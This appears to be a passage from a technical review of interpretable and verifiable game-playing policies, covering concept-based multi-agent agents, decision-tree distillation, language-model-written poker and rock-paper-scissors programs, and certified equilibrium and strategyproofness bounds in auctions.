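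Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a game of tag, where defenders try to keep attackers from reaching a goal. Each defender predicts five concepts: which attacker to pursue, whether that attacker is within tagging range, which strategy the attackers are following, and every attacker's relative position and orientation.

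The "hard" version chooses its actions from these concepts alone. The "soft" version predicts only the first three concepts but has an extra channel for other information. A step called whitening removes correlations between the channel and the concepts, though the channel could still carry the same information in a less direct form. The table gives the defenders' win rates.

| Game | No concepts | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected |
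|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Simulated, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulated, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

The most striking result came from real robots, where correcting the network's concepts raised the win rate from 25 to 95 percent, recovering most of the performance lost outside simulation. Each policy played 20 games, but a rise from 5 wins to 19 is too large to be chance. The robots move differently from their simulated versions, and without correction the network misjudged the attackers' strategy more than half the time.

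These corrections, however, came from a program rather than a human. It supplied the true value of every mispredicted concept at every time step, far faster than a person could. The most valuable corrections were to position and orientation, which a program can calculate from the robots' tracked coordinates. Without those two corrections, the win rate was 20 percent. The result therefore shows that replacing a faulty part of the network with an exact calculation works well, but reveals little about what a human supervisor could achieve.

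Correcting more concepts did not always help. With real robots, the defenders won 80 percent of games when the program corrected only position and orientation, but 60 percent when it also corrected range and target. Each version was tested in 20 games, so the difference could be due to chance. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the extra corrections worsen the prediction of strategy. If so, an expert who fixes one error might cause another.

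The concepts affect behaviour. Forcing the strategy concept to "left" made the defenders move left to intercept, and forcing the range concept to "in range" made them try to tag far more often. The probes in Capture the Flag provide no evidence that the concepts they detect affect behaviour.

The concepts are also tailored to one set of opponents, scripted attackers that swept left, swept right or moved at random. The strategy concept has only these three values, so the network would have to label any new plan as one of them. The published experiments don't include an exploiter trained against these defenders. A natural attack would be to start left and finish right.

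Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, remove the need for an expert to choose the concepts. Each agent has a fixed number of concept slots, 8 to 24 in their tests. For each slot, the network calculates a probability p that the concept is present and mixes two learned lists of numbers, one for presence and one for absence:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Training pushes each agent's concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct what that agent observed, and the team's combined concepts to retain enough to reconstruct the full game state. The action values are a linear function of the weighted concepts.

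The researchers interpret each concept afterwards by changing it and measuring how much the reconstruction of each part of the observation changes, such as an enemy's state. They then match each part to a different concept. Every part gets a label even when several concepts share its information, so the labels can make the network look more neatly organized than it is. In one StarCraft battle, a concept matched to a particular enemy unit became much more active just as the team began a coordinated counter-attack, which is suggestive but only a single example.

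Sun and colleagues report win rates that match or beat those of other methods, but only in cooperative tasks, where no opponent learns to exploit the team. Learned concepts are also harder to correct. An expert can tell whether an attacker is in range and fix that value if the model gets it wrong, but a concept without a definition has no correct value for the expert to supply.

### Explaining trained agents directly

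Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against relying on such designs. They think building interpretability into a network often reduces performance, scales poorly to many agents and can fail to capture behaviour that emerges from the agents' interaction. In their view, extracting a simpler model, such as a decision tree, has similar limits. They propose applying tools from vision and language research directly to the trained networks, which requires no change to the agents.

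The tag experiments are some evidence against the first objection, since the hard concept policies won far more simulated games than the policy without concepts. But this baseline was weak. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag. The concepts were also designed to contain everything the task required. The objection is much stronger in a game where nobody can list the relevant concepts in advance.

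Researchers have tried several of the proposed tools on competitive agents, mostly in board games. They have used linear probes on AlphaZero, a Hex agent and the Capture the Flag agents. Activation patching and steering have both changed Leela Chess Zero's preferred moves, and Lin and colleagues traced some of its moves through sparse features. In Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues also used saliency maps, which show how sensitive an output is to each pixel. The agent's estimate of its future reward was sensitive to the flag, the other players and the on-screen information.

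The proposals specific to groups of agents have much less evidence to support them. Poupart and colleagues suggest using activations to identify which agents play similar roles, decoding the messages that agents learn to send each other, and steering a swarm to cooperate more. They call these directions speculative and report no experiments. Their paper also does not test their suggestions for editing an agent's learned associations or tracing its decisions back through the network with relevance scores.

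They also warn that explanations of trained networks can be illusory and often predict little, and they call for tests outside the agents' training conditions. With several agents, such a test should include unfamiliar teammates and opponents. For example, researchers could copy the activation of the Capture the Flag agent's teammate-flag unit from one situation into another and record how the agent's movements change, first with a teammate from its own training population, then with a human, then against an opponent trained to exploit it. If the effect appeared only with the familiar teammate, the unit's label would still be accurate, but it would not help predict what the agent does with unfamiliar teammates or opponents.

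## Decision trees and programs in place of neural networks

Poupart and colleagues prefer to explain the trained networks themselves, partly because they doubt that simpler copies can capture the joint behavior of many agents. But a person might be able to read all of a simpler copy. Researchers have copied networks into decision trees and, more recently, had language models write game-playing policies directly as programs. Both methods produce a new policy, so a tester has to measure its exploitability separately.

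### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the nearest opponent is within two metres. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. A tree of depth 6 contains at most 63 questions, and it takes at most six of them to reach an action.

Distillation means training a simple model to copy a complex one. The standard method for turning a policy into a tree is VIPER, which dates from 2018. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, lay out its steps:

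1. Play games with the latest tree (or with the network, in the first round) and record the states that come up.
2. Resample the recorded states so that those where a wrong action costs most appear more often.
3. Query the network for its action in each of these states.
4. Fit a new tree to the network's answers and return to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in fresh games.

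The weight of a state s in the second step is

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first and then plays as usual. Suppose two states are each worth 10. If the worst action in one would leave 9, its weight is 1. If the worst action in the other would leave −10, its weight is 20, and it appears 20 times as often in the training data.

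The tree has to play its own games because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) give the example of a driving program that steers into a wall. The network avoids walls, so records of its driving don't show what to do there. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 small copies of trained networks. On control tasks and simulated robots, copies trained only on states the network had reached did worse than copies that also trained on states they had reached themselves.

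In a game, Q(s, a) also depends on how the opponents reply, and the network learned its Q-values against its training opponents. A mistake that those opponents never punished gets a low weight, so the tree may be least accurate in the states an exploiter would target.

A tree that outputs a single action can't randomise either. In the Kuhn poker example, player 2 does best by bluffing with a third of their jacks. A tree that copies the network's most likely action for each card always passes with the jack, so it gives up the 1/9 of a chip per hand that bluffing earns against player 1's queens. Storing action frequencies in the tree's leaves would avoid this.

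### Trees for a team

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to several agents with two algorithms. One of them, IVIPER, trains a tree for one agent at a time while the others keep their networks. Each tree therefore learns to work with networks, although its teammates after training will be trees that make their own mistakes.

MAVIPER builds the agents' trees together. It records games in which all the trees from the previous round play, and weights each state by how much one agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do. It then grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level to one tree, it fits temporary trees to predict what every agent's finished tree will do in each training example. It drops the examples where too few agents are predicted to act correctly, because one agent's right move often doesn't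 help if the others get theirs wrong.

Milani and colleagues tested trees of depth 6 or less in three simple simulated games. When one agent used a MAVIPER tree of depth 6 and the rest kept their networks, its team retained over 75 percent of its original performance in every game.

The difference between the algorithms was larger when whole teams used trees. In one game, two defenders must cover two targets, and an adversary doesn't know which target is the real one. Defenders with trees of depth 4 played against adversaries trained by five methods. MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77 percent of games and IVIPER's in 33 percent. Trees fitted directly to the network's games, without VIPER's loop, succeeded in 24 percent. In a predator-and-prey game, however, MAVIPER clearly beat IVIPER in only two of the settings tested.

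The trees may explain why MAVIPER's defenders did better. Each relied mostly on the position of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on the position of the real one. The IVIPER defenders were likely to leave the other target uncovered, and an adversary could guess from their movements which target was real. A tester could find this strategic weakness by reading the trees. But the 77 percent is an average against five adversaries that had not trained specifically against these trees, and one that had might do much better.

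MAVIPER's joint training is slow. Chen and colleagues' HYDRAVIPER draws one shared set of examples for the whole team, weighted by how much the team would lose by taking its worst joint action, and then fits each tree separately. It matched the best earlier methods in a fraction of the time, in both team games and traffic-signal control.

### Proving something about the copy

A tree is often easier to check exhaustively than a network, so researchers may prove a property of the tree and then claim it for the network, even though the two can choose different actions. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* for groups of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for targets. Their trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of held-out states. They translated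 the trees into input for a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in a formal model. The checker calculated a 0.3 percent chance of a collision, below their limit of 1 percent, and 16 of the 18 properties they specified held.

The evidence that this applies to the networks comes from simulation. Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks many times, and the safety results differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is useful evidence about typical flights, but the proof covers only the model.

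An episode can last 200 steps, so a tree that agrees with its network 97.9 percent of the time can still disagree with it several times in one episode. If disagreements were independent, the two would agree at every step of a 200-step episode only about 1.4 percent of the time. After one disagreement, the network may enter states that the tree would have avoided.

To carry a guarantee across, one would need a limit on disagreement in every situation instead of an average. Suppose that in each situation the copy and the original could differ with probability at most ε. Over T decisions they would act identically throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so their win rates against any opponent could differ by at most

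1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, the bound is about 5 percentage points. But if both policies are deterministic, a single disagreement in any situation makes ε equal to 1, and the bound then gives no information. Cooperating drones have no reason to seek out situations where the policies disagree, but an opponent might steer play into them, as KataGo's adversary did with rings. Proving that the policies never disagree would require verifying the network, which the tree was meant to make unnecessary.

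The drone proof has another gap. The model checker calculates the risk for each pair of drones, treating the others as random processes estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, and then adds up the risks for all pairs. For seven drones the total is 0.41 percent. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could add at most 1.68 percentage points. That would bring the total to about 2.1 percent, not "well below 1 percent" as they say. They acknowledge that provably conservative bounds would require a different technique.

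Using the tree itself as the policy, as Milani and colleagues intend, avoids the transfer problem. A proof about the tree then applies to the deployed player, to the extent that the model of its environment is correct. The network's game results are no longer evidence of how well the deployed player performs, because the tree is a different and usually weaker player.

### A language model that writes best responses

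Programs can be more compact than trees because they can do arithmetic and store past inputs. Verma and colleagues searched for short programs that imitate a network driving a simulated racing car. One of their programs controls acceleration with two of the car's 29 sensors, and sets a slightly higher target for engine speed when the car is very close to the centre line. The programs drove less well than the network, but more smoothly, and they coped better with unfamiliar tracks. The researchers had to fix the programs' general form in advance with a template.

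A language model can write a program without such a template. In Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO), Hennes and colleagues keep PSRO's loop but use a language model to write each new policy as a program, replacing the reinforcement learning that normally trains it. In each iteration, the model receives the game's rules and either the code of the programs in the current equilibrium mixture or a summary of how they play. It writes a program that should beat the mixture. CSRO then tests the program, may revise it, and adds it to the set of programs.

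Hennes and colleagues ran 20 iterations with Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared three ways of handling the revisions. ZeroShot accepts the model's first attempt. LinearRefinement tests the program against the mixture and, if it loses, returns the score to the model for another attempt, up to ten times. AlphaEvolve, a large evolutionary system, keeps several separate populations of programs, repeatedly has the model modify the better ones, and selects for a higher score against the mixture.

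CSRO builds on LLM-PSRO, a 2025 demonstration. In LLM-PSRO, a language model used the opponents' full source code to write several candidate programs, and the system kept the best one. The system did not revise its programs, and its developers tested them only against each other.

LinearRefinement stops as soon as the new program breaks even. This is easy to achieve because the games are symmetric and zero-sum, so a copy of the mixture would already break even on average. AlphaEvolve continues to search for higher-scoring programs, but these, like PSRO's networks, may still fall short of a true best response.

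### Results in two games

Hennes and colleagues tested CSRO in repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 rounds per match, and repeated Leduc hold'em, with 100 hands per match. The rock-paper-scissors opponents were 43 hand-written bots from programming contests. The three Leduc opponents were a bot that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and one that plays a near-equilibrium computed with CFR+, a fast version of counterfactual regret minimisation.

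The main baseline, PSRO-IMPALA, is ordinary PSRO with a recurrent network trained by the reinforcement-learning algorithm IMPALA. The table gives the average result per match and the loss to the worst opponent in the test set.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Rock-paper-scissors, worst loss | Leduc, average | Leduc, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
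| CSRO with LinearRefinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| CSRO with ZeroShot | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO-IMPALA | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | – | – |
| CFR+ | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

CSRO easily beats PSRO-IMPALA in both games. The rock-paper-scissors result means little, because a program that plays at random averages about zero against every bot, which is far better than PSRO-IMPALA does. PSRO also did badly in Rudolph and colleagues' tests. Contextual regret minimisation, a self-play method from an earlier study, has a higher average and a smaller worst loss than all three versions of CSRO in the table.

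The ranking within CSRO is uncertain too. AlphaEvolve has the smallest worst loss in rock-paper-scissors, but its margin of error is 20.3 and it had only three runs. Its average in Leduc is higher than CFR+'s only because it won 110.3 a match from the opponent that always calls, while CFR+ won 62.1. It won less than CFR+ did from the opponent that folds.

One comparison supports the use of the PSRO loop. When the language model wrote rock-paper-scissors programs without information about its opponents, the average was still 135.3, but the worst loss was 614.2, compared with 66.7 for ZeroShot with summaries of the opponents. So the model wasn't simply reproducing a good strategy from its training data, although Hennes and colleagues accept that the data probably contained rock-paper-scissors strategies.

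A finished program also plays without calling the language model. Hennes and colleagues compare this with agents that query a language model on every turn, which means 1,000 queries per match. They leave open whether CSRO could handle games as large as Stratego, where descriptions of the state and the opponents' strategies might not fit in the language model's input.

### How far the worst loss can be trusted

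The worst loss is only a lower bound on exploitability, as with the rock-paper-scissors tester who had no always-paper opponent. The set of opponents in Leduc is especially weak. Every version of CSRO did worst against CFR+, which, like Cepheus in limit hold'em, does nothing to provoke mistakes, and the other two opponents hardly play to win. CFR+ gets a perfect 0.0 in this test because its most dangerous opponent is a copy of itself. Unlike the CSRO programs, it is also supported by theory, which shows that repeating a near-equilibrium limits the average loss against every opponent. Hennes and colleagues describe CSRO's 4.4 as competitive with CFR+, but nobody knows how much higher CSRO's true exploitability is.

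The published code of the best Leduc program suggests a way to attack it. The program estimates the value of each legal action and takes the one with the highest estimate, so it never randomises. Its estimates depend on its private card, the public card, the betting, and counts of how its opponent acted in earlier hands. The opponent knows all of these except the private card, so with a copy of the code they could calculate what the program would do with a jack, a queen or a king, and often work out its card from its bet.

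An opponent could also manipulate the program's counts. After 20 folds in the same situation, the program estimates the chance of another fold at 21/23, and it would take 19 calls to bring the estimate down to a half. Hennes and colleagues present the resulting behaviour, relentless bluffing against an opponent who always folds, as a strength. But an opponent could exploit it by folding for a while when it would lose little, then calling only with good cards. It is unclear whether the later winnings would cover the losses from folding within 100 hands, but training an exploiter could test this.

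The best rock-paper-scissors program randomises only in the first round and to break ties. An opponent who runs a copy of it during the match should predict most of its moves and win far more than any of the 43 bots did. CSRO's final strategy makes this somewhat harder, because it draws one program from a mixture before each match. But the opponent has 1,000 rounds to identify which one it faces, and Hennes and colleagues suspect that the mixture often puts most of its weight on the newest program.

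In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites the PSRO algorithm itself, and a best-response function measures the exploitability of the result. Exact exploitability is much harder to compute for CSRO's Leduc programs, because they remember earlier hands and the search must therefore cover a whole match. A tester could still freeze a program's memory partway through a match and compute an exact best response for the next hand.

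### Reading the best programs

Hennes and colleagues support their claim that CSRO's programs are interpretable by examining the best program from each game. They do not test whether readers can understand the programs.

The rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. Eight look for patterns that follow the opponent's last one to eight moves, and 11 assume that the opponent repeats itself after a fixed number of rounds. Others assume that the opponent is trying to predict the program. Each predictor has a score that rises when the predictor is right and fades over time. Its vote is weighted by the fifth power of that score, so doubling the score multiplies the vote's weight by 32.

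Each part of this program is easy to explain, but to predict the next move by hand, a reader would have to update 32 scores and many tables of counts after every round. Running the code gives the answer immediately, but this is no advantage over a neural network, which can also be run.

The opening comment in the Leduc program describes a strategy built around a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code contains no such parameter. A reader who relied on the comment would misunderstand the program.

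The program also miscounts the cards. If it holds a king and nobody has bet, the opponent has a king with probability 1/5, because one of the five remaining cards is a king. The program calculates 1/3 because it stores one entry for each rank instead of one for each card. It halves the weight of a king when the opponent calls in the first betting round without raising, so an opponent could disguise kings by calling. Li and colleagues found that guesses of this kind about hidden cards made their programs more exploitable.

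Anyone who reads the code closely can find these faults, which would be very hard to do with a network's weights. But the faults survived in a program that Hennes and colleagues chose as an example of transparent reasoning, so readable code still needs someone to check it.

The programs were also chosen for their high average winnings against the test opponents, which do not indicate their weight in the final mixture. Explaining the mixture would require reading every program with substantial weight and understanding why each is necessary for the equilibrium.

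*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. It examines the simplest programs that fit well, rather than the best-fitting ones, and treats them as hypotheses about the players. The same choice would make sense in CSRO, where a much shorter program might play nearly as well as the one with 32 predictors.

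### Measuring readability

How readable a policy is depends partly on whether someone wants to follow one decision or understand the whole policy. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have a depth of 15, so tracing any action takes at most 15 questions, but each tree contains about 1,800. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly objects that VIPER can produce trees too deep for people to work through.

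Kohler and colleagues measure the two aspects separately, using the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrite every policy as plain Python in which each operation is visible. Trees choose actions faster than networks, but a small network can be smaller in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best across all tasks and both measures. Small policies could play Pong well, but none solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in its state.

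They also measured how long it takes to verify a network. They generated 500 random queries for each task about whether any state in a given region would make the policy choose an action in a given range. For a lunar lander, a useful query would be whether it ever thrusts towards the ground when already close to it. They timed only the queries for which the solver proved that no such state exists, because only those results establish safety.

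Verification time grew roughly exponentially with the network's size and with the time it took to choose an action. This agrees with earlier theoretical work, but the networks were tiny, no larger than 16 × 16, and every task had a single agent. The experiment left out trees because verifying them requires different software and the times would not be comparable, so it doesn't show how much time verifying a tree instead of a network would save.

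Programs may have no such curve to measure. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also have a language model write best responses as code, and they point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that verifying arbitrary programs is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every question about what every possible program will do. Particular programs can still be easy to verify, especially if they have no unbounded loops.

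A more direct test of readability is whether people can predict what a policy will do from an explanation of it, a property called simulatability. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test for game-playing programs and their code. The closest study is *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), in which people watched 20 steps of an agent's behaviour and predicted its next five actions. Some of the agents were hand-written programs, but the participants never saw the code.

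Human studies are expensive, so researchers sometimes have a language model make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model can make predictions without using the explanation. In poker, for example, it might predict a sensible bet from its general knowledge of the game rather than from the code.

A better experiment would give one group of people the code and the record of a match, give another group only the record, and compare their predictions of the next moves. The people with the code could then try to write an opponent that beats the program. If they succeeded, the opponent's winnings would be a new lower bound on the program's exploitability.

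## Auctions, where distance from equilibrium can be bounded from above

An exploiter gives only a lower bound on a policy's weakness. In limit hold'em, researchers obtained upper bounds by traversing the whole game tree. That is impossible in an auction where values and bids can be any number in a range. But in many auctions, a small change in a bid usually changes the expected payoff only slightly, so results for a finite set of bids can bound what a bidder could gain from the bids in between.

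### Bids as functions of private values

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) note in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* that the US Treasury has sold bills in a multi-unit auction of this kind since 1929.

Each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, called their value, but knows only the probability distribution of the others' values. A strategy is a function that turns a value into a bid. Strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no bidder can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy, and an ε-equilibrium if no bidder can gain more than ε by doing so. The ε limit may apply at every value a bidder could have ("ex interim") or only on average over those values ("ex ante").

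Suppose there are two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each bids half their value. If both instead bid 0.6 of it, the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 0.6, so a bid b in that range wins with probability b/0.6. A bidder with value v can then expect

(v − b) × b/0.6

which is highest at b = v/2. The payoffs are

bidding 0.6v: 0.4v × v = 2v²/5

bidding v/2: (v/2) × (v/1.2) = 5v²/12

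so the best deviation gains v²/60. The gain is largest at v = 1, where it is 1/60. The average of v² is 1/3, so the average gain is 1/180.

A small ε guarantees less here than low exploitability does in two-player poker, because an auction isn't a zero-sum game between the bidders. When both bidders bid 0.6 times their values, each earns 2/15 on average instead of the 1/6 they would earn in equilibrium. The difference of 1/30 is six times what either could gain by changing only their own strategy. A bidder who plays the equilibrium strategy can also earn nothing, because a rival who always bids just over 0.5 would win every time. The rival would earn roughly nothing on average, so a self-interested bidder wouldn't do this, but a hostile one might.

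### Learning to bid by self-play

Exact equilibria are known for only a few kinds of auction. For other auctions, researchers train a network for each bidder to map the bidder's value to a bid. The networks learn by bidding against each other.

*Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) explains why ordinary gradient training fails in auctions. In any single auction, a slightly different bid would not change a loser's payoff, and a winner would have earned more by bidding slightly less. Following these gradients therefore drives every bid to zero. The paper's method instead makes many randomly altered copies of a network, measures each copy's average payoff over many simulated auctions, and moves the weights towards the alterations that earned more. These averages account for higher bids winning more often.

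The networks came close to equilibrium in every auction where the equilibrium was known. They are not guaranteed to do so in general. Even finding an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard for some multi-item auctions, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Where the equilibrium is unknown, it is necessary to check how much a bidder could gain by deviating from the network's strategy.

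### From a finite set of bids to an upper bound

Pieroth and Sandholm start with N samples of the rivals' bids, taken either from the trained strategies or from records of real auctions. They lay a grid with spacing w over the possible values and bids. For each value on the grid, they calculate how much each bid on the grid would have gained over the current strategy, averaged across the samples. The largest gain they find is only an estimate, because the samples may be unrepresentative and the best deviation may lie between grid points. Their theorem adds an allowance for each problem:

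largest true gain ≤ largest gain on the grid + sampling allowance + grid allowance

If the values are independent, this holds for every bidder and every value at once, with probability at least 1 − 3δ. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the sampling allowance is

4√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((2/N) ln(2n/δ))

where n is the number of bidders. The pseudo-dimension d measures how varied the possible payoff functions are, and so how many samples it takes before all the averages are reliable together.

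For a first-price auction of one item, the grid allowance is

3E(w) + E(Lw), where E(x) = (1 − J(x)/N)x + 2J(x)/N

Here L limits how steeply the strategy's bids rise with value. A bidder's payoff in a sampled auction jumps where their bid overtakes the highest rival bid. J(x) is the largest number of samples with such a jump within distance x of any one bid. In the other samples, moving the bid by x changes the payoff by at most x.

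The grid allowance is small only if the rivals' bids are well spread out. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore assume that no narrow range of values is too likely and that each strategy is smooth. For a single item, bids must also rise strictly with value, neither too steeply nor too gradually. Bidding 0.6 of one's value satisfies these conditions. It compresses the bids to 0.6 of the original range, which raises their density from 1 to about 1.67. A bidder with a limited budget might bid the same amount for a range of values, which would violate the conditions.

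The allowances can be large even in the two-bidder example. With a million samples, a spacing of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the published formulas give a total of about 0.19 even if d is only 1, which is more than ten times the largest true gain, 1/60. With a billion samples and a spacing of 0.00001, the total falls to about 0.007. A tester who has the trained networks can generate a billion bids with little computation, but a tester who relies on auction records can't.

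The formulas are loose partly because the proof has to cover several kinds of auction. In a first-price auction of one item, a bidder who rounds a deviating bid up to the next grid point still wins whenever the original bid would have won, and the rounding costs at most w. A bound designed for this auction could use that fact.

Bidders' information is often related. A company with a high estimate of an oil field's worth can expect its rivals to have high estimates too, so each possible estimate implies a different distribution of rival bids. Pieroth and Sandholm group samples with similar estimates and add an allowance for how much those distributions differ within a group. The resulting bound covers only the average gain. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik claimed a similar guarantee in 2019 but withdrew it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that their argument did not account for strategies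 whose bids depend on the bidder's own information.

The bounds worsen quickly as the number of items grows. In a general combinatorial auction, people can bid on any bundle of items, and l items form 2^l − 1 bundles. Trying 100 bids for each bundle means a million combinations for two items and 10¹⁴ for three. The pseudo-dimension also grows roughly as l × 2^l. Pieroth and Sandholm acknowledge this growth and suggest looking for better bounds where the items are substitutes or complements. They leave it to later work to apply their method to computed strategies in realistic auctions.

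### Auctions in several stages

In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) trained and checked strategies for games in which bidders learn something between rounds. In one game, three bidders compete for two identical items, sold one after the other in first-price auctions. Each bidder wants one item, so the first winner drops out. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, the known equilibrium is to bid a third of one's value in the first round and half in the second.

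The verifier divides each range of signals and bids into 64 steps. A signal is whatever a player learns before acting, such as their value or an earlier price. The verifier tests only deviations that respond the same way to all signals within a step. It estimates their payoffs from about two million simulated games, then compares the highest payoff with the trained strategy's. On one GPU, this takes about two minutes for a two-stage game and five hours for a similar game with four stages.

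The table gives the results for networks trained with PPO. The third column shows how much less the network earns than the equilibrium strategy when its opponents play the equilibrium. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

| Auction | Stages | Shortfall from known equilibrium | Verifier's estimate of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
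| First-price | 2 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 4 | 0.0000 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Second-price | 2 | −0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.0000 | 0.0039 |

These amounts are small, since each bidder earns about 0.25 on average in the two-stage auctions. But the largest possible gain, like exploitability, can't be negative, so the estimate of −0.0016 is too low. It came out negative because the best stepwise strategy did worse than the smooth one the network had learned. In a pricing game where one firm sees the other's price before setting its own, an estimate for the second firm was −0.086. Payoffs in that game are larger, but the estimate is still too low by at least roughly 0.086. With too few simulations, the verifier overestimates the gain instead, because it picks the highest of many noisy averages.

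Pieroth and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes an upper bound on the gain from smooth deviations as the number of simulations and then the number of steps go to infinity. Unlike Pieroth and Sandholm's theorem, this result doesn't bound the error of an estimate with 64 steps. The proof also assumes that payoffs change continuously, which is false when an indivisible item goes to the highest bidder. The published figures are therefore good evidence that the strategies are close to equilibrium, but not certified upper bounds.

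Pieroth and colleagues also show why the opponents' strategies must be smooth. Suppose one player moves first and earns 1 if the other responds with +1, and −1 otherwise. The second player responds with +1 only if the first move is exactly √2. A grid of binary fractions never contains √2, however fine it is, so the verifier would compute a best payoff of −1 for the first player, who could earn 1 by playing √2. A neural network's response usually can't change at a single point like this, but it can change within a range narrow enough to fall between the points of a 64-step grid.

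The verifier is most useful where no equilibrium is known. In a two-stage second-price auction with three identical bidders, whose networks were trained separately, one bidder learned to bid lower in the first round than in the standard equilibrium, and the other two learned to bid higher. The verifier estimated that none of them could gain as much as 0.001 by deviating. Pieroth and colleagues found no earlier report of this equilibrium. Because the auction has more than one equilibrium, a bidder trained for one may face rivals playing another, and the estimated gains don't apply to such a mixture.

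### Certifying the auction itself

A network can also run the auction, deciding from the bids who wins and what they pay. The seller may want the auction to be strategyproof, meaning that no bidder can gain by misreporting their values, whatever the others bid. A second-price auction of one item is strategyproof. For several items, a network called RegretNet learns auctions that earn high revenue and are approximately strategyproof. Its training penalises regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying. However, the training uses gradient search to find profitable lies, and this may miss the most profitable one.

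*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) computes the best lie exactly. Each hidden unit in its networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network reduces to linear formulas once we know which units have positive inputs. An integer program represents each unit's state with a 0-or-1 variable, and a solver searches the combinations while proving that the ones it skips can't contain a better lie.

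This required replacing RegretNet's softmax, which turns scores into winning probabilities, with a similar function made of linear pieces. The networks had one hidden layer of 128 units for one bidder and two such layers for two bidders buying two items. The table gives average regret for one bidder, with each item worth between 0 and 1.

| Auction | Seconds per certificate | Regret found by gradient search | Certified regret |
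|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 7.2 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 5.8 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 5.0 | – | 0.021 |
| 2 bidders, 3 items | 160.7 | – | 0.034 |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 71.8 | – | 0.024 |

Across all the two-item networks, gradient search found between 53 and 84 percent of the certified regret on average. Adding items usually increases certification time more than adding bidders does, because each certificate covers only one bidder's lies, and that bidder can lie about every item.

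The networks in the last three rows may charge an honest bidder more than their items are worth. Dropping the guarantee against this makes certification much faster, cutting it to 0.03 seconds for one bidder and two items. The network for that setting overcharged in 5.5 percent of cases, by at most 0.0053.

Each certificate covers every possible lie for one set of true values. Curry and colleagues certified 1,000 random sets for each of the smaller auctions and 250 for each of the larger ones. A few had regret of around 0.1, and other sets might have more. The averages are therefore statistical estimates built from exact calculations. One network for a single bidder earned revenue of 0.568, while the best strategyproof auction earns 0.55, so the extra revenue must have come from the network's failure to be fully strategyproof.

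*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) proves strategyproofness for all possible values at once in single-item auctions. Such an auction is strategyproof if a winner who raises their bid still wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Integer programs search over all possible values of the other bids for a bidder who would win with one bid but lose with a higher one. For n bidders, this takes n² programs. If none finds such a case, the proof is complete.

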